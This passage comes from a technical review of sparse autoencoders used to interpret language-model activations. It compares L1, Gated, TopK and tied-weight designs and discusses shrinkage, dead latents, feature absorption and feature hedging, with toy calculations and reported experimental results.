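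Shrinkage grew with the penalty, as the theory predicts. At layer 20 of Gemma, tripling λ from 0.00004 to 0.00012 lowered γ from 0.87 to 0.77 in standard autoencoders. Gated SAEs at the same site had values between 0.997 and 1.04. In Gemma, one standard autoencoder at layer 20 and one Gated SAE at layer 6 had γ above 2, so γ is informative only when training has otherwise gone well.

The group also tested whether the better reconstructions came with latents that were harder to understand. Five raters for Pythia and seven for Gemma, all authors or colleagues with experience of the task, judged 342 latents in total without knowing which design each came from. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each latent was interpretable, scored as 2, 1 and 0. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. (One figure caption labels the same interval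 95%.) A test of whether Gated latents were more interpretable fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The advantage was largest for MLP outputs, at 0.40, and absent for the residual stream. The group concluded that the two kinds of latent are similarly interpretable, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

*SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* reports a separate test in which researchers used latents to edit a model's activation vectors and steer how it completed sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob. Gated SAEs consistently outperformed standard ones. Wieciech and colleagues note that Gated SAEs have since become a common baseline.

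### Is it enough to correct the magnitudes?

The Gated SAE's advantage could come entirely from its more accurate activation strengths. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on GELU-1L using a procedure called "rescale and shift". They took trained L1 autoencoders with the same number of latents as the Gated SAEs, froze all their weights, and learned one scale and one shift for each latent. The frozen encoder still determined which latents fired, so the scale and shift changed only how strongly they fired. The result has the same architecture as a Gated SAE, but its encoder rows and decoder columns come from standard L1 training.

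Rescale and shift removed the shrinkage, but at a given L0 it improved loss recovered only slightly and closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAEs. Correcting the magnitudes after training is therefore not a substitute for keeping the penalty away from them during training.

The group concluded that Gated SAEs learn better encoder and decoder directions. That is plausible, because the L1 loss favors directions that let the autoencoder reconstruct its inputs with a smaller total activation. But the procedure also froze the threshold at which each latent switches on. In a standard encoder, the same bias sets both this threshold and the amount subtracted from the activation, so training can't tune them separately. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from the thresholds. The group thought that removing the many weak activations of standard autoencoders might be an easy way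 to close part of it.

Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence about directions. Performance fell when they let the third term of the Gated loss update the decoder too. The only change was that the decoder's columns also had to suit the gate's shrunken outputs, so L1 training can make a dictionary worse.

The group also compared the dictionaries on their own, using the greedy search described earlier in place of the encoders. Gated dictionaries had a small but real advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best standard one. So on this one-layer model, much of the Gated SAE's advantage seems to come from the encoder, which includes both its rows and its thresholds.

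In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, the best standard dictionary came from an autoencoder trained with a light penalty, with about 99 active latents per input. It beat dictionaries trained with heavier penalties even when the greedy search could use only a few latents. The team saw similar results at other sites and in larger models. A heavy penalty therefore seems to damage the columns, though Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution that L0 is sensitive to the many tiny activations of standard autoencoders.

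This suggests a different repair, training with a light penalty and removing the weaker activations afterwards. Gao and colleagues independently found that this sometimes works better than training with a heavier penalty to reach the same sparsity. One could remove activations below a fixed threshold or keep only a fixed number of the largest ones.

### Refitting the activations for each input

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit by the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, reports that correcting the magnitudes closed 91% of an L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap. This seems to support the opposite conclusion.

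The audit used a procedure from Gao and colleagues. It runs the encoder on an input, records which latents are active, and searches for the non-negative activations of those latents that minimise the squared error. The decoder stays fixed, and no other latents may switch on. If the encoder's activations already minimised this error, refitting would leave them unchanged.

Bal applied it to a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is absent 95% of the time. The model dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22. He then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional vectors, some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK, which simply keeps the k largest activations. He refitted one of each kind, both with about four active latents, on 5,000 new vectors:

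| | L0 | Reduction in squared error | Average change in active magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The 22.5% increase is clear evidence of shrinkage, since the TopK autoencoder, which has no penalty, shows no such shift. The 91% reflects more than shrinkage, because refitting also removed 65% of the TopK autoencoder's error, where there was no shrinkage to correct. In both designs, refitting also narrows the amortisation gap described earlier.

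Refitting can do much more than rescale and shift, as the earlier worked example shows. The encoder returned 1.8 for feature 3 when it was present alone with strength 2, but 0.6 each for features 1 and 3 when both were present with strength 2. Refitting gives 2 in every case because it is done separately for each input. Rescale and shift uses the same two numbers for a latent on all inputs, so it can turn both 1.8 and 0.6 into 2 only by multiplying by zero and adding 2, which would make the activation useless for measuring strength.

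The two results don't conflict, because Bal's audit allowed a more powerful correction and measured a different gap. Bal's 91% is a share of the L1 autoencoder's own error, so 100% would mean perfect reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how far a repaired L1 autoencoder was from a better-trained one.

Gao and colleagues applied the audit's refitting procedure to ReLU autoencoders trained on a language model's activations and compared the results with TopK autoencoders. Refitting raised the ReLU autoencoders' activations on average and noticeably improved both reconstruction and next-token prediction, but it closed only part of the gap to TopK. Since refitting finds the best magnitudes for each input, the rest of the gap must come from the decoder columns or from the choice of active latents.

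The toy model probably makes refitting look unusually effective. An average input contains only about 1.1 of the 22 represented features, but refitting can adjust about four latents to match a vector of eight numbers. It can therefore often reconstruct the input well even from imperfect directions. If the percentages in the table apply to the average errors Bal reports for these settings, refitting leaves the L1 autoencoder with an error of about 0.0013 and TopK with about 0.0037. L1 would then have the lower error, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found on a language model.

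### L1 against TopK when the features are known

Because the toy features are known, the audit can also check the directions themselves. It counts a feature as recovered if some decoder column has a cosine of at least 0.90 with its direction, ignoring the sign. The figures are averages over three training runs before any refitting:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Squared error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
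|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

With about four active latents, TopK found every represented feature in all three runs, while L1 missed about five of the 22. Changing the magnitudes afterwards cannot recover the missed features, so the audit also gives some support to the view that L1 training leads to worse directions. However, at higher L0 the two designs recovered similar shares of the features, and TopK differed mainly in having a reconstruction error several times smaller.

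The L1 rows also complicate the advice to train with a light penalty. Here the heaviest penalty gave by far the best directions, whereas on language models the lightly penalised dictionaries reconstructed best. One likely reason is that the toy inputs contain so few features that even four active latents are more than necessary. Another is that the studies scored different things. A dictionary can reconstruct accurately without containing the true directions, as the TopK autoencoder with k = 13 did.

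The audit also found features that rescaling or refitting the activations cannot restore, even though the dictionary contains their directions. In the TopK autoencoder with k = 4, two of the 22 recovered features had a cosine above 0.999 with their best-matching column, but the latent never fired when the feature was present. The toy model had stored each of these features in the direction opposite to another feature, and the autoencoder had learned a single latent for each pair. That latent fires for one feature in the pair, but its input is negative when the other is present, so the ReLU returns zero.

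On the toy model, Bal ran these firing tests only on TopK autoencoders, but a standard ReLU encoder sets negative inputs to zero in the same way. He also tested a published L1 autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a language model, against 83 concepts. Seven concepts matched a decoder column at a looser cosine threshold of 0.5, and for one of those seven the latent never fired on the test prompts about the concept. The audit's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features were inert, comes from the deliberately poor autoencoder with k = 13, where the latents nearest to 17 of the 22 features never fired. That figure needs careful interpretation because most of those latents had not passed the 0.90 test. In a later run with a fixed random seed, 18 features passed the test and 3 of them were inert.

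## What else does the penalty distort?

Shrinkage is easy to attribute to the L1 penalty, because removing the penalty largely removes the shrinkage. Other faults are harder to attribute, even if they were first found in L1 autoencoders. Autoencoders without an L1 penalty still have to limit the number of active latents and minimise reconstruction error, so they may share those faults.

### Dead and nearly dead latents

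Bricken and colleagues measured each latent's density, which is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Many of their density histograms had two peaks, which in one run were at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. By their informal judgement, almost all latents around the higher-density peak were interpretable and almost none around the lower-density peak were. They named the lower-density group the ultralow density cluster. Ideally, every latent would be either meaningful or completely dead. In runs with many latents and a large λ, the two groups overlapped, but the researchers could still separate them by also looking at each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder row and decoder column.

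Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the work on another one-layer model and described his results in a comment published with the paper. More than half of his latents fell into such a cluster. Their decoder columns differed, but almost all their encoder rows pointed in the same direction, and 95% of these very rare latents fired at once on one input. The same direction appeared when he trained with a different random seed, suggesting it was a real property of the transformer. He could not work out what the direction meant, and when he forced an autoencoder to avoid it, a new cluster formed along another direction.

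In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation that needs no hidden feature. On this account, the L1 penalty switches latents off before they have found a useful direction. While latent i is active, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is

```
−2 (r · d_i) + λ
```

where r is the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. If the column d_i points towards something missing, the first term is negative and can outweigh λ, so training raises the activation. For a useless column, r · d_i is near zero on average and λ dominates, so training lowers the activation until it reaches zero. The ReLU then passes no gradient, and nothing in the loss turns the latent back on.

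The shared direction follows from how training lowers an activation. Each such step changes the encoder row by a small multiple of −x̄. Some neurons in the transformer are only ever weakly active, and subtracting the decoder bias leaves nearly the same non-zero number in their coordinates of x̄ on every input. The changes to the encoder weights on those neurons therefore always have the same sign and add up. If the number is −0.1, for example, the weight keeps increasing, and its product with −0.1 acts as an additional negative bias. Training pushes the weights on all other neurons towards zero. The remaining weights depend on the transformer, so they would be similar for every dying latent and every random seed.

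As this predicts, Anthropic found that rows in the cluster had almost all their weight on the weakly active neurons. Ordinary latents had similar weights on those neurons, but also large weights on others.

A latent's weights receive a gradient only when it fires, so the process should slow down as the latent fires less often. This fits with what Bricken and colleagues observed, that longer training turned more of the ultralow density latents into fully dead ones. Ultralow density latents and dead latents are probably two stages of the same failure.

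In the resampling procedure described earlier, Bricken and colleagues picked an input for each restarted latent with probability proportional to the square of the autoencoder's loss on that input. They made the new encoder row a fifth as long as the average live one, so that the latent would fire only weakly at first. Anthropic also tried "ghost grads", an extra loss term that gives dead latents a gradient. It helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones.

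The L1 penalty only partly causes dead latents. Its constant slope pushes a barely active latent down as hard as a strong one, but the ReLU prevents a dead latent from recovering. Bricken and colleagues also saw more dead latents with a high learning rate, small batches or repetitive data. Anthropic's later recipe kept an L1 penalty and had under 1% dead latents. Latents can also die without an L1 penalty. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports two dead latents in a GPT-2 large autoencoder that instead used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs.

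### Merged directions

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions g_1 and g_2 and are both present with strength 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature reconstructs the input with two activations of 1, so the L1 norm is 2. A single latent with the unit-length column (g_1 + g_2)/√2 reconstructs the same input with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The L1 norm is lower because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined.

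The combined latent also lowers L0, from 2 to 1, so any sparsity objective favours it here. But the two objectives differ when the features have unequal strengths. If g_2 has strength 0.5, the combined latent can supply equal parts of both features, with the latent for g_1 adding the rest:

| Strengths | Code | L1 norm | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Separate latents | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | Combined latent | 1.41 | 1 |
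| 1 and 0.5 | Separate latents | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 0.5 | Combined latent plus latent for g_1 | 1.21 | 2 |

All four codes reconstruct their inputs exactly. In the unequal case, using the combined latent reduces the L1 norm but not the number of active latents. A penalty on that number would favour merging there only if the benefit of using fewer latents outweighed some reconstruction error, so L1 encourages merging in a wider range of cases.

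Merging two features requires a third dictionary column if they also occur separately. The post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that L1 training may therefore produce latents for common combinations of features and leave some less common features unrepresented.

The post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that autoencoders learn latents for combinations of features in a controlled setting. Its artificial data was inspired by an example in which each object has one of five colours and one of three shapes. Eight latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, could describe every object with an L1 norm of 2. Fifteen latents, one for each combination, would reduce the norm to 1.41. A wider dictionary can therefore give sparser activations while matching the underlying features less closely.

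Bricken and colleagues may have seen this in a real model. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. They had expected one latent for "the" and another for physics. They noted that having a separate latent for each combination of word and context gives a sparser code, and that "our L1 penalty may be pushing the model too far towards sparsity".

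However, they thought the transformer itself probably represents some of these pairings. In a one-layer model, the effects of different features on each possible next token's score approximately add up. With separate features for "the" and physics, the model could only add a bonus for words that follow "the" to a bonus for words common in physics. A feature for the pairing lets it give an extra bonus to words that are likely only when both apply. For example, one latent for gravitation and field theory raised the scores of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" after "the".

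Such predictions do not settle the matter, because a column that just added the two separate directions would also favour words that are common in physics and often follow "the". A better argument for finer latents is that some reveal distinctions nobody was looking for. The group's 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three. One activated more on letters and another on digits, while the third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded its strongest examples and found that they encoded ordinary text. This shows that a split can be meaningful, but not that every split reflects how the model represents the data.

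Leask, Bussmann and colleagues later looked for merged latents by training a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). It split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the dictionary's latents are not the simplest available units, but it does not prove that the language model builds the Einstein latent from those parts.

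*MetaSAEs* provides evidence that merging does not require an L1 penalty. It adds a penalty on decomposable latents to BatchTopK training while holding the average L0 at 64. The resulting latents fired together less often than those from ordinary BatchTopK training, even after adjusting for how often each one fired, and had higher automated interpretability scores. The effect grew with the weight of the new penalty and was absent when that weight was zero. So ordinary BatchTopK training had left some latents more mixed than an average L0 of 64 required.

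### Feature absorption

Merging needs no extra latent if one of the features never occurs alone. Take a general feature g_1, "starts with S", and a specific feature g_2, the word "short". Whenever g_2 is present, g_1 is too. Two latents can then divide the inputs between them:

- The latent for "short" has the column (g_1 + g_2)/√2, so it supplies both features at once.
- The latent for "starts with S" has the column g_1 but stays off when the word is "short". An encoder row of g_1 − g_2 achieves this, since it returns 1 for other words starting with S and 0 for "short".

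Every reconstruction is still exact. On "short", the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.41 and L0 falls from 2 to 1. But a person looking at the general latent would see it fire on many words that start with S, and could easily miss that it doesn't fire on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

They also proved that the L1 norm falls steadily as absorption increases. In their proof, a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The encoder row of the general latent is g_1 − δg_2, and the column of the specific one is g_2 + δg_1. If a fraction p of inputs contain both features and a fraction q contain only the general one, the average L1 norm is

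```
p(2 − δ) + q
```

In the proof, the second column can grow longer than one, but columns in the standard autoencoder have length one. With that constraint, the average is p(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + q, which still falls throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1. The conclusion therefore holds, although the saving is 0.59p instead of p.

An L0 penalty, which counts active latents, decreases only when absorption is complete, because both latents remain active on inputs with both features for every δ below 1. Both objectives therefore favour full absorption, but the L1 penalty decreases with every step towards it. L1 can also favour partial absorption. In one toy experiment, where the strength of the general feature varied, the two latents had activations of 1.27 and 0.22 when both features had strength 1. Their sum was 1.49 instead of 2, with no reduction in L0.

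Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B by having it name the first letter of a word, a task with a known answer for every input. They gave the model prompts with a few solved examples followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from the activation vector. Then, for each probe, they found the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction.

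No autoencoder detected first letters as well as the probes did. Sparser autoencoders tended to have latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Autoencoders with a high L0 tended to have latents that missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

The main case study comes from layer 3, in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. Latent 6510 did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead.

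The decoder column of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" was about five times latent 6510's typical activation, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's ability to name the letter far more than zeroing any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the column before zeroing the latent, so the model was relying on the part of the column that represented the first letter, and not just on the word's other properties.

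To measure how common such cases were, the group looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted such a word as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect on the answer than any other and its column pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. It probably understates the problem, because it leaves out words for which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The test also works only up to layer 17 of the model's 26, because after that the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

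Absorption differs from harmless splitting. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", and together they covered the letter well. To allow for such splits, the group searched for sets of latents before counting misses. An absorbed feature has no such small set, because its exceptions may be spread over many word-specific latents. Anyone using a single latent to detect something such as deceptive behaviour could miss cases without any sign of a problem. The Arabic-script latent described earlier had a similar gap.

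Most of this evidence comes from JumpReLU autoencoders rather than L1 ones. The case study and the large survey used Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. Its autoencoders set values below a learned threshold to zero, leave larger ones unchanged, and are trained with a penalty on L0. Chanin and colleagues also trained a smaller number of standard L1 autoencoders on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on the Llama model. All of these showed absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats absorption and composite features as consequences of sparsity regularisation in general. Replacing L1 with another sparsity objective is therefore not enough to prevent absorption. However, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the encoder to the decoder removed it in small experiments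 on artificial data.

### Feature hedging

Absorption is worse in wide dictionaries, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrower ones have a different problem. If the autoencoder has too few latents to represent every feature, a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

Their simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. The general feature is present in 25% of inputs, and the specific one in a fifth of those and nowhere else. If the latent represents only the general feature, it misses the specific one in 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Now turn both its encoder row and its decoder column by an angle θ towards the specific feature. Ignoring the biases, the average error is

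```
0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)
```

The minimum is at about 13 degrees, where the error is 0.038. At that angle, the latent reconstructs the general feature slightly wrongly when that feature occurs alone, but this is offset by a better reconstruction when the two features occur together. The specific feature's share of the direction is 0.24 times the general feature's. In the trained autoencoder, the ratio was about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

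The L1 penalty has little influence on this hedging. Turning the latent raises its average activation only from 0.250 to 0.255, and the latent still fires on the same inputs, so increasing λ did not remove the hedging. Chanin and colleagues attribute the effect to the squared error, which is lower when the autoencoder reconstructs two features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly.

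In another set-up, the second feature could also occur alone, but was twice as likely when the first was present. A latent that mixed in the second feature would also fire on inputs containing only that feature, which increases the penalty. The latent mixed in the second feature with λ = 0.001 but learned the correct direction with λ = 0.1. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent mixed in a *negative* amount of the second feature, and a higher λ did not help. Even when the features were independent and the latent was correct, the decoder bias included an average amount of the feature that had no latent.

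To measure hedging in language models, the group trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then continued training each one with and without 64 added latents. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder columns should lose the directions that the new latents take over. The group measured how much of the difference in the old decoder columns between the two runs lay along the new columns, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. Using the decoder helps distinguish hedging from absorption, which changes the general latent's encoder row but not its decoder column.

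On Gemma, hedging was far more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. The researchers also added a single latent to an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links. The same kind of relation between general and specific features produced hedging in the toy example.

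Changing the width therefore reduces one fault but worsens another. Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design in which small groups of latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, have the same trade-off. They reduce absorption, but each small group acts as a narrow autoencoder and hedges more. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an unsuitable L0 can also make latents mix correlated features.

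BatchTopK autoencoders appeared to hedge more than L1 autoencoders in the tests on Gemma. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty may suppress some of the mixing between positively correlated features, as it did in their toy model. If so, removing the penalty would make hedging worse.

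## Should the encoder be the transpose of the decoder?

Absorption requires a latent's encoder row to differ from its decoder column. In the earlier example, the latent for "starts with S" had the column g_1 but the row g_1 − g_2, which kept it off for "short". Tied weights rule this out, because each row must equal the matching column. The two founding groups made opposite choices here, which *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of Cunningham's team, sets side by side:

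```
tied      x̂ = Wᵀ ReLU(W x + b)
untied    x̂ = Vᵀ ReLU(W x + b) + c
```

The second formula covers the design of Bricken and colleagues, because subtracting the decoder bias from the input has the same effect as changing b.

### The case for one matrix

Cunningham and colleagues gave three reasons for tying the encoder to the decoder. They expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be the same or nearly the same. Using one matrix also halves the memory for weights, from about 4.2 million weights to 2.1 million for n = 512 and m = 4,096. Finally, each feature then has only one direction to interpret.

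Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Aligned Training* that researchers use the encoder to detect concepts and the decoder to steer the model, which means adding a direction to its activations to change its behaviour. A latent that detects a concept well may steer the model poorly towards that concept if its encoder and decoder directions differ.

Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss of performance from tying the encoder to the decoder on the residual stream, but they saw some loss on MLP activations, where separate matrices also kept more latents alive. They gave no figures for either comparison. One possible reason for the difference is that MLP activations have just passed through a non-linearity and are mostly positive, so their directions may overlap more.

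### What a separate encoder can do

Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder weights differ during training and found that the encoder did not become the transpose of the decoder. When latents had similar decoder columns, their encoder rows were further apart. They think this prevents crosstalk, in which one latent responds to another's feature. For example, the three base64 latents described earlier have similar columns and similar rows, but the rows are further apart than the columns.

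Two features in a plane show what the tilt achieves. Let d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. If the rows equal the columns, an input of d_1 alone gives 1 for latent 1 and 0.8 for latent 2, although the second feature is absent. Now use these rows instead:

```
w_1 = (1, −4/3)     w_1 · d_1 = 1     w_1 · d_2 = 0
w_2 = (0, 5/3)      w_2 · d_1 = 0     w_2 · d_2 = 1
```

Each row is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so it ignores that feature completely. The table gives the activations of latents 1 and 2 when the features present have strength 1:

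| Features present | Tied, no bias | Tied, bias −0.8 | Untied, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Second only | 0.8 and 1 | 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | 1.8 and 1.8 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

A bias of −0.8 stops the false activations in the tied version, but a feature of strength 1 then has an activation of 0.2 when it occurs alone and 1 when it occurs with the other feature. The untied rows give the correct strengths in every case.

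However, both untied rows have length 5/3, so random noise in the input disturbs their outputs 1.67 times as much as it would for a row of length one. An encoder trained on noisy data should therefore tilt its rows only part of the way.

Each untied row has a cosine of 0.6 with its own column. More generally, if two features have cosine ρ, the rows that separate them have cosine √(1 − ρ²) with their columns. With more neighbours, smaller overlaps lower this cosine just as much. If a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each of three mutually perpendicular neighbours, the row that separates it from them has a cosine of only 0.5 with its own column.

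This matches the median that Neel Nanda found in the replication described earlier. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the two directions are far from identical but much closer than unrelated directions, whose cosine is near zero. In his comment on the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Nanda took this as evidence against tying the encoder to the decoder. He argued that the encoder learns the best direction for detecting a feature despite interference from similar ones, while the decoder approximates the feature's true direction regardless of interference.

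The measurement shows that training makes encoder rows differ from their decoder columns, but not that the difference helps. A low cosine could come from useful separation, from absorption, or from a latent that never learned anything. In the absorption example, the row g_1 − g_2 has a cosine of 0.71 with its column g_1. Bricken and colleagues did not report a controlled comparison with tied weights.

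### More latents than dimensions

Exact separation works for two features in a plane but fails for three. Suppose a third feature points along d_3 = (0, 1), which equals (5/3) d_2 − (4/3) d_1. The row w_2 gives 5/3 for this feature, more than the 1 it gives for d_2. No other choice of w_2 would exclude both other features, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to both d_1 and d_3.

The same limit applies in any number of dimensions. Separating m features exactly requires each encoder row to have a dot product of 1 with its own decoder column and 0 with all the others, so W_e W_d must be the m × m identity matrix. The identity matrix has rank m, but W_e W_d has rank at most n because it maps through n dimensions. When m is larger than n, some rows must therefore have nonzero dot products with other latents' columns.

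A negative bias can still help, because the ReLU turns small responses into zeros. Suppose the three features occur one at a time, always with strength 1. A unit vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other unit vector, so even a tied encoder row responds most strongly to its own feature. The cosines between the three directions are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so a bias of −0.8 leaves only the correct latent on, with an activation of 0.2. An untied encoder can multiply the rows by 5 and use a bias of −4, which makes that activation exactly 1. This works for any number of distinct directions.

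A bias does not reliably suppress interference between features when their strengths vary or they occur together. With the tied rows and a bias of −0.8, latent 2 has an activation of 0.8 when the first feature is present at strength 2, and 0.6 when the first and third features are both present at strength 1, even though the second feature is absent in both cases. A bias of −1.4 would silence latent 2 when the first and third features occur together at strength 1, but also when its own feature is present alone at strength 1. Biases therefore work best when few features are active at once and their overlaps are small.

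*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015), which analyzes tied autoencoders, also concludes that hidden units need a trainable encoder bias to be sparse. The bias matters less when something else sets the threshold, as in TopK autoencoders. Gao and colleagues found that removing the encoder bias from these slowed convergence slightly but did not affect the final reconstruction error.

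### Absorption in a toy model

The strongest argument for tying comes from the toy-model study of absorption in the previous section. It trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the other three in 5%, all with strength 1. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four.

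The researchers then allowed one of the rarer features to occur only when the general one was present, which produced full absorption. When both features were present, the general latent had an activation of 0 and the specific one 1.42. The rows and columns showed the same pattern as in the "short" example.

Absorption became partial when the general feature's strength varied slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. When both features were present, the specific latent's activation stayed at 1.37 regardless of the general feature's strength, so the general latent had to make up the difference. The general latent's activation was 0.20 when the general feature had strength 1, 0.10 at strength 0.9, and 0 at strength 0.75.

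Absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared alone in 5% of its occurrences, and it was stronger with the larger penalty. When both features were present, the general latent still returned 0.61 with λ = 0.005. With λ = 0.02, it returned 0 and the specific latent returned 1.40. The specific latent's decoder column then mixed the two features about equally. When the specific feature appeared alone, this latent returned 0.70, so the reconstruction contained about half of each feature, although the general feature was absent.

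With tied weights, the autoencoder learned the true directions. For a latent to fire on g_1 but not on g_1 + g_2, its encoder row needs a negative g_2 component. This doesn't worsen the reconstruction when the weights are untied, because the decoder column can remain g_1. Tying the weights puts the same negative component in the decoder column, so the latent adds it to the reconstruction whenever it fires.

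Another latent can cancel this error, but it has to be active to do so. Let the tied latents be (g_1 − g_2)/√2 and (g_1 + g_2)/√2. When both features are present, only the second latent fires, with an activation of 1.41. When the general feature is present alone, both latents fire at 0.71. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, but the saving on one kind of input comes with an extra cost on the other. At the rates in the toy model, the L1 norms are:

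| Solution | General feature alone (20% of inputs) | Both features (5% of inputs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True directions | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Absorption, untied | 1 | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Mixed directions, tied | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.35 |

In the toy model, the specific feature accompanied the general one 20% of the time. At that rate, absorption with untied weights has a lower L1 penalty than the true directions, but the mixed directions, the alternative with tied weights, have a higher penalty than both. The ranking changes if the specific feature accompanies the general one more often. At 50%, with the general feature still in 25% of inputs, the penalty before its coefficient would average 0.375 for the true directions and 0.354 for the mixed ones. Ignoring the biases, the penalty would favor the mixed directions in a tied autoencoder above about 41%. Tying therefore removes the route to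 absorption with the lowest penalty, but it does not guarantee the right directions.

In the same study, the researchers repeated the test with superposition, using ten features in nine dimensions with pairwise cosines of about ±0.1. Untied training still produced absorption and tied training still found the true directions, but the tied autoencoder could no longer reconstruct its inputs perfectly. They did not test tying on a language model or on the colour-and-shape data that makes autoencoders learn combined features.

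Tying the weights does not prevent feature hedging. In the earlier example with one latent, the encoder row and decoder column turned by the same angle towards the feature that had no latent, so requiring them to be equal would not prevent this. Chanin and colleagues found the same mixing when they calculated the loss for a single latent with tied weights.

### What tying costs on language models

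Brzozowski and Chung have since compared tied and untied autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual streams of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Tying the weights reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

This conflicts with the earlier finding that tying did no harm on the residual stream. The relative sizes of the dictionaries may explain the difference. Cunningham and colleagues used at most eight latents per dimension, whereas the Pythia dictionary here had about 21. More latents in the same space means more overlap between decoder columns, and a tied encoder cannot tilt its rows away from those columns to compensate. The new comparison did not measure whether tying reduced absorption, so it is unclear whether the benefit seen in toy models also occurs in language models.

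### Starting tied, then training freely

As a compromise, many later recipes start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then let the two matrices change independently. Anthropic adopted this in its April 2024 recipe, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes it as a default in the SAEBench code.

The method makes each latent useful from the first step. Suppose a latent has the same unit vector d as its encoder row and decoder column, no bias, and a positive dot product a with the input. On its own, it reduces the squared error by a². If the decoder column instead points in an unrelated random direction, almost perpendicular to the input, the same activation increases the squared error by about a². Both the error and the L1 penalty then push the latent to switch off.

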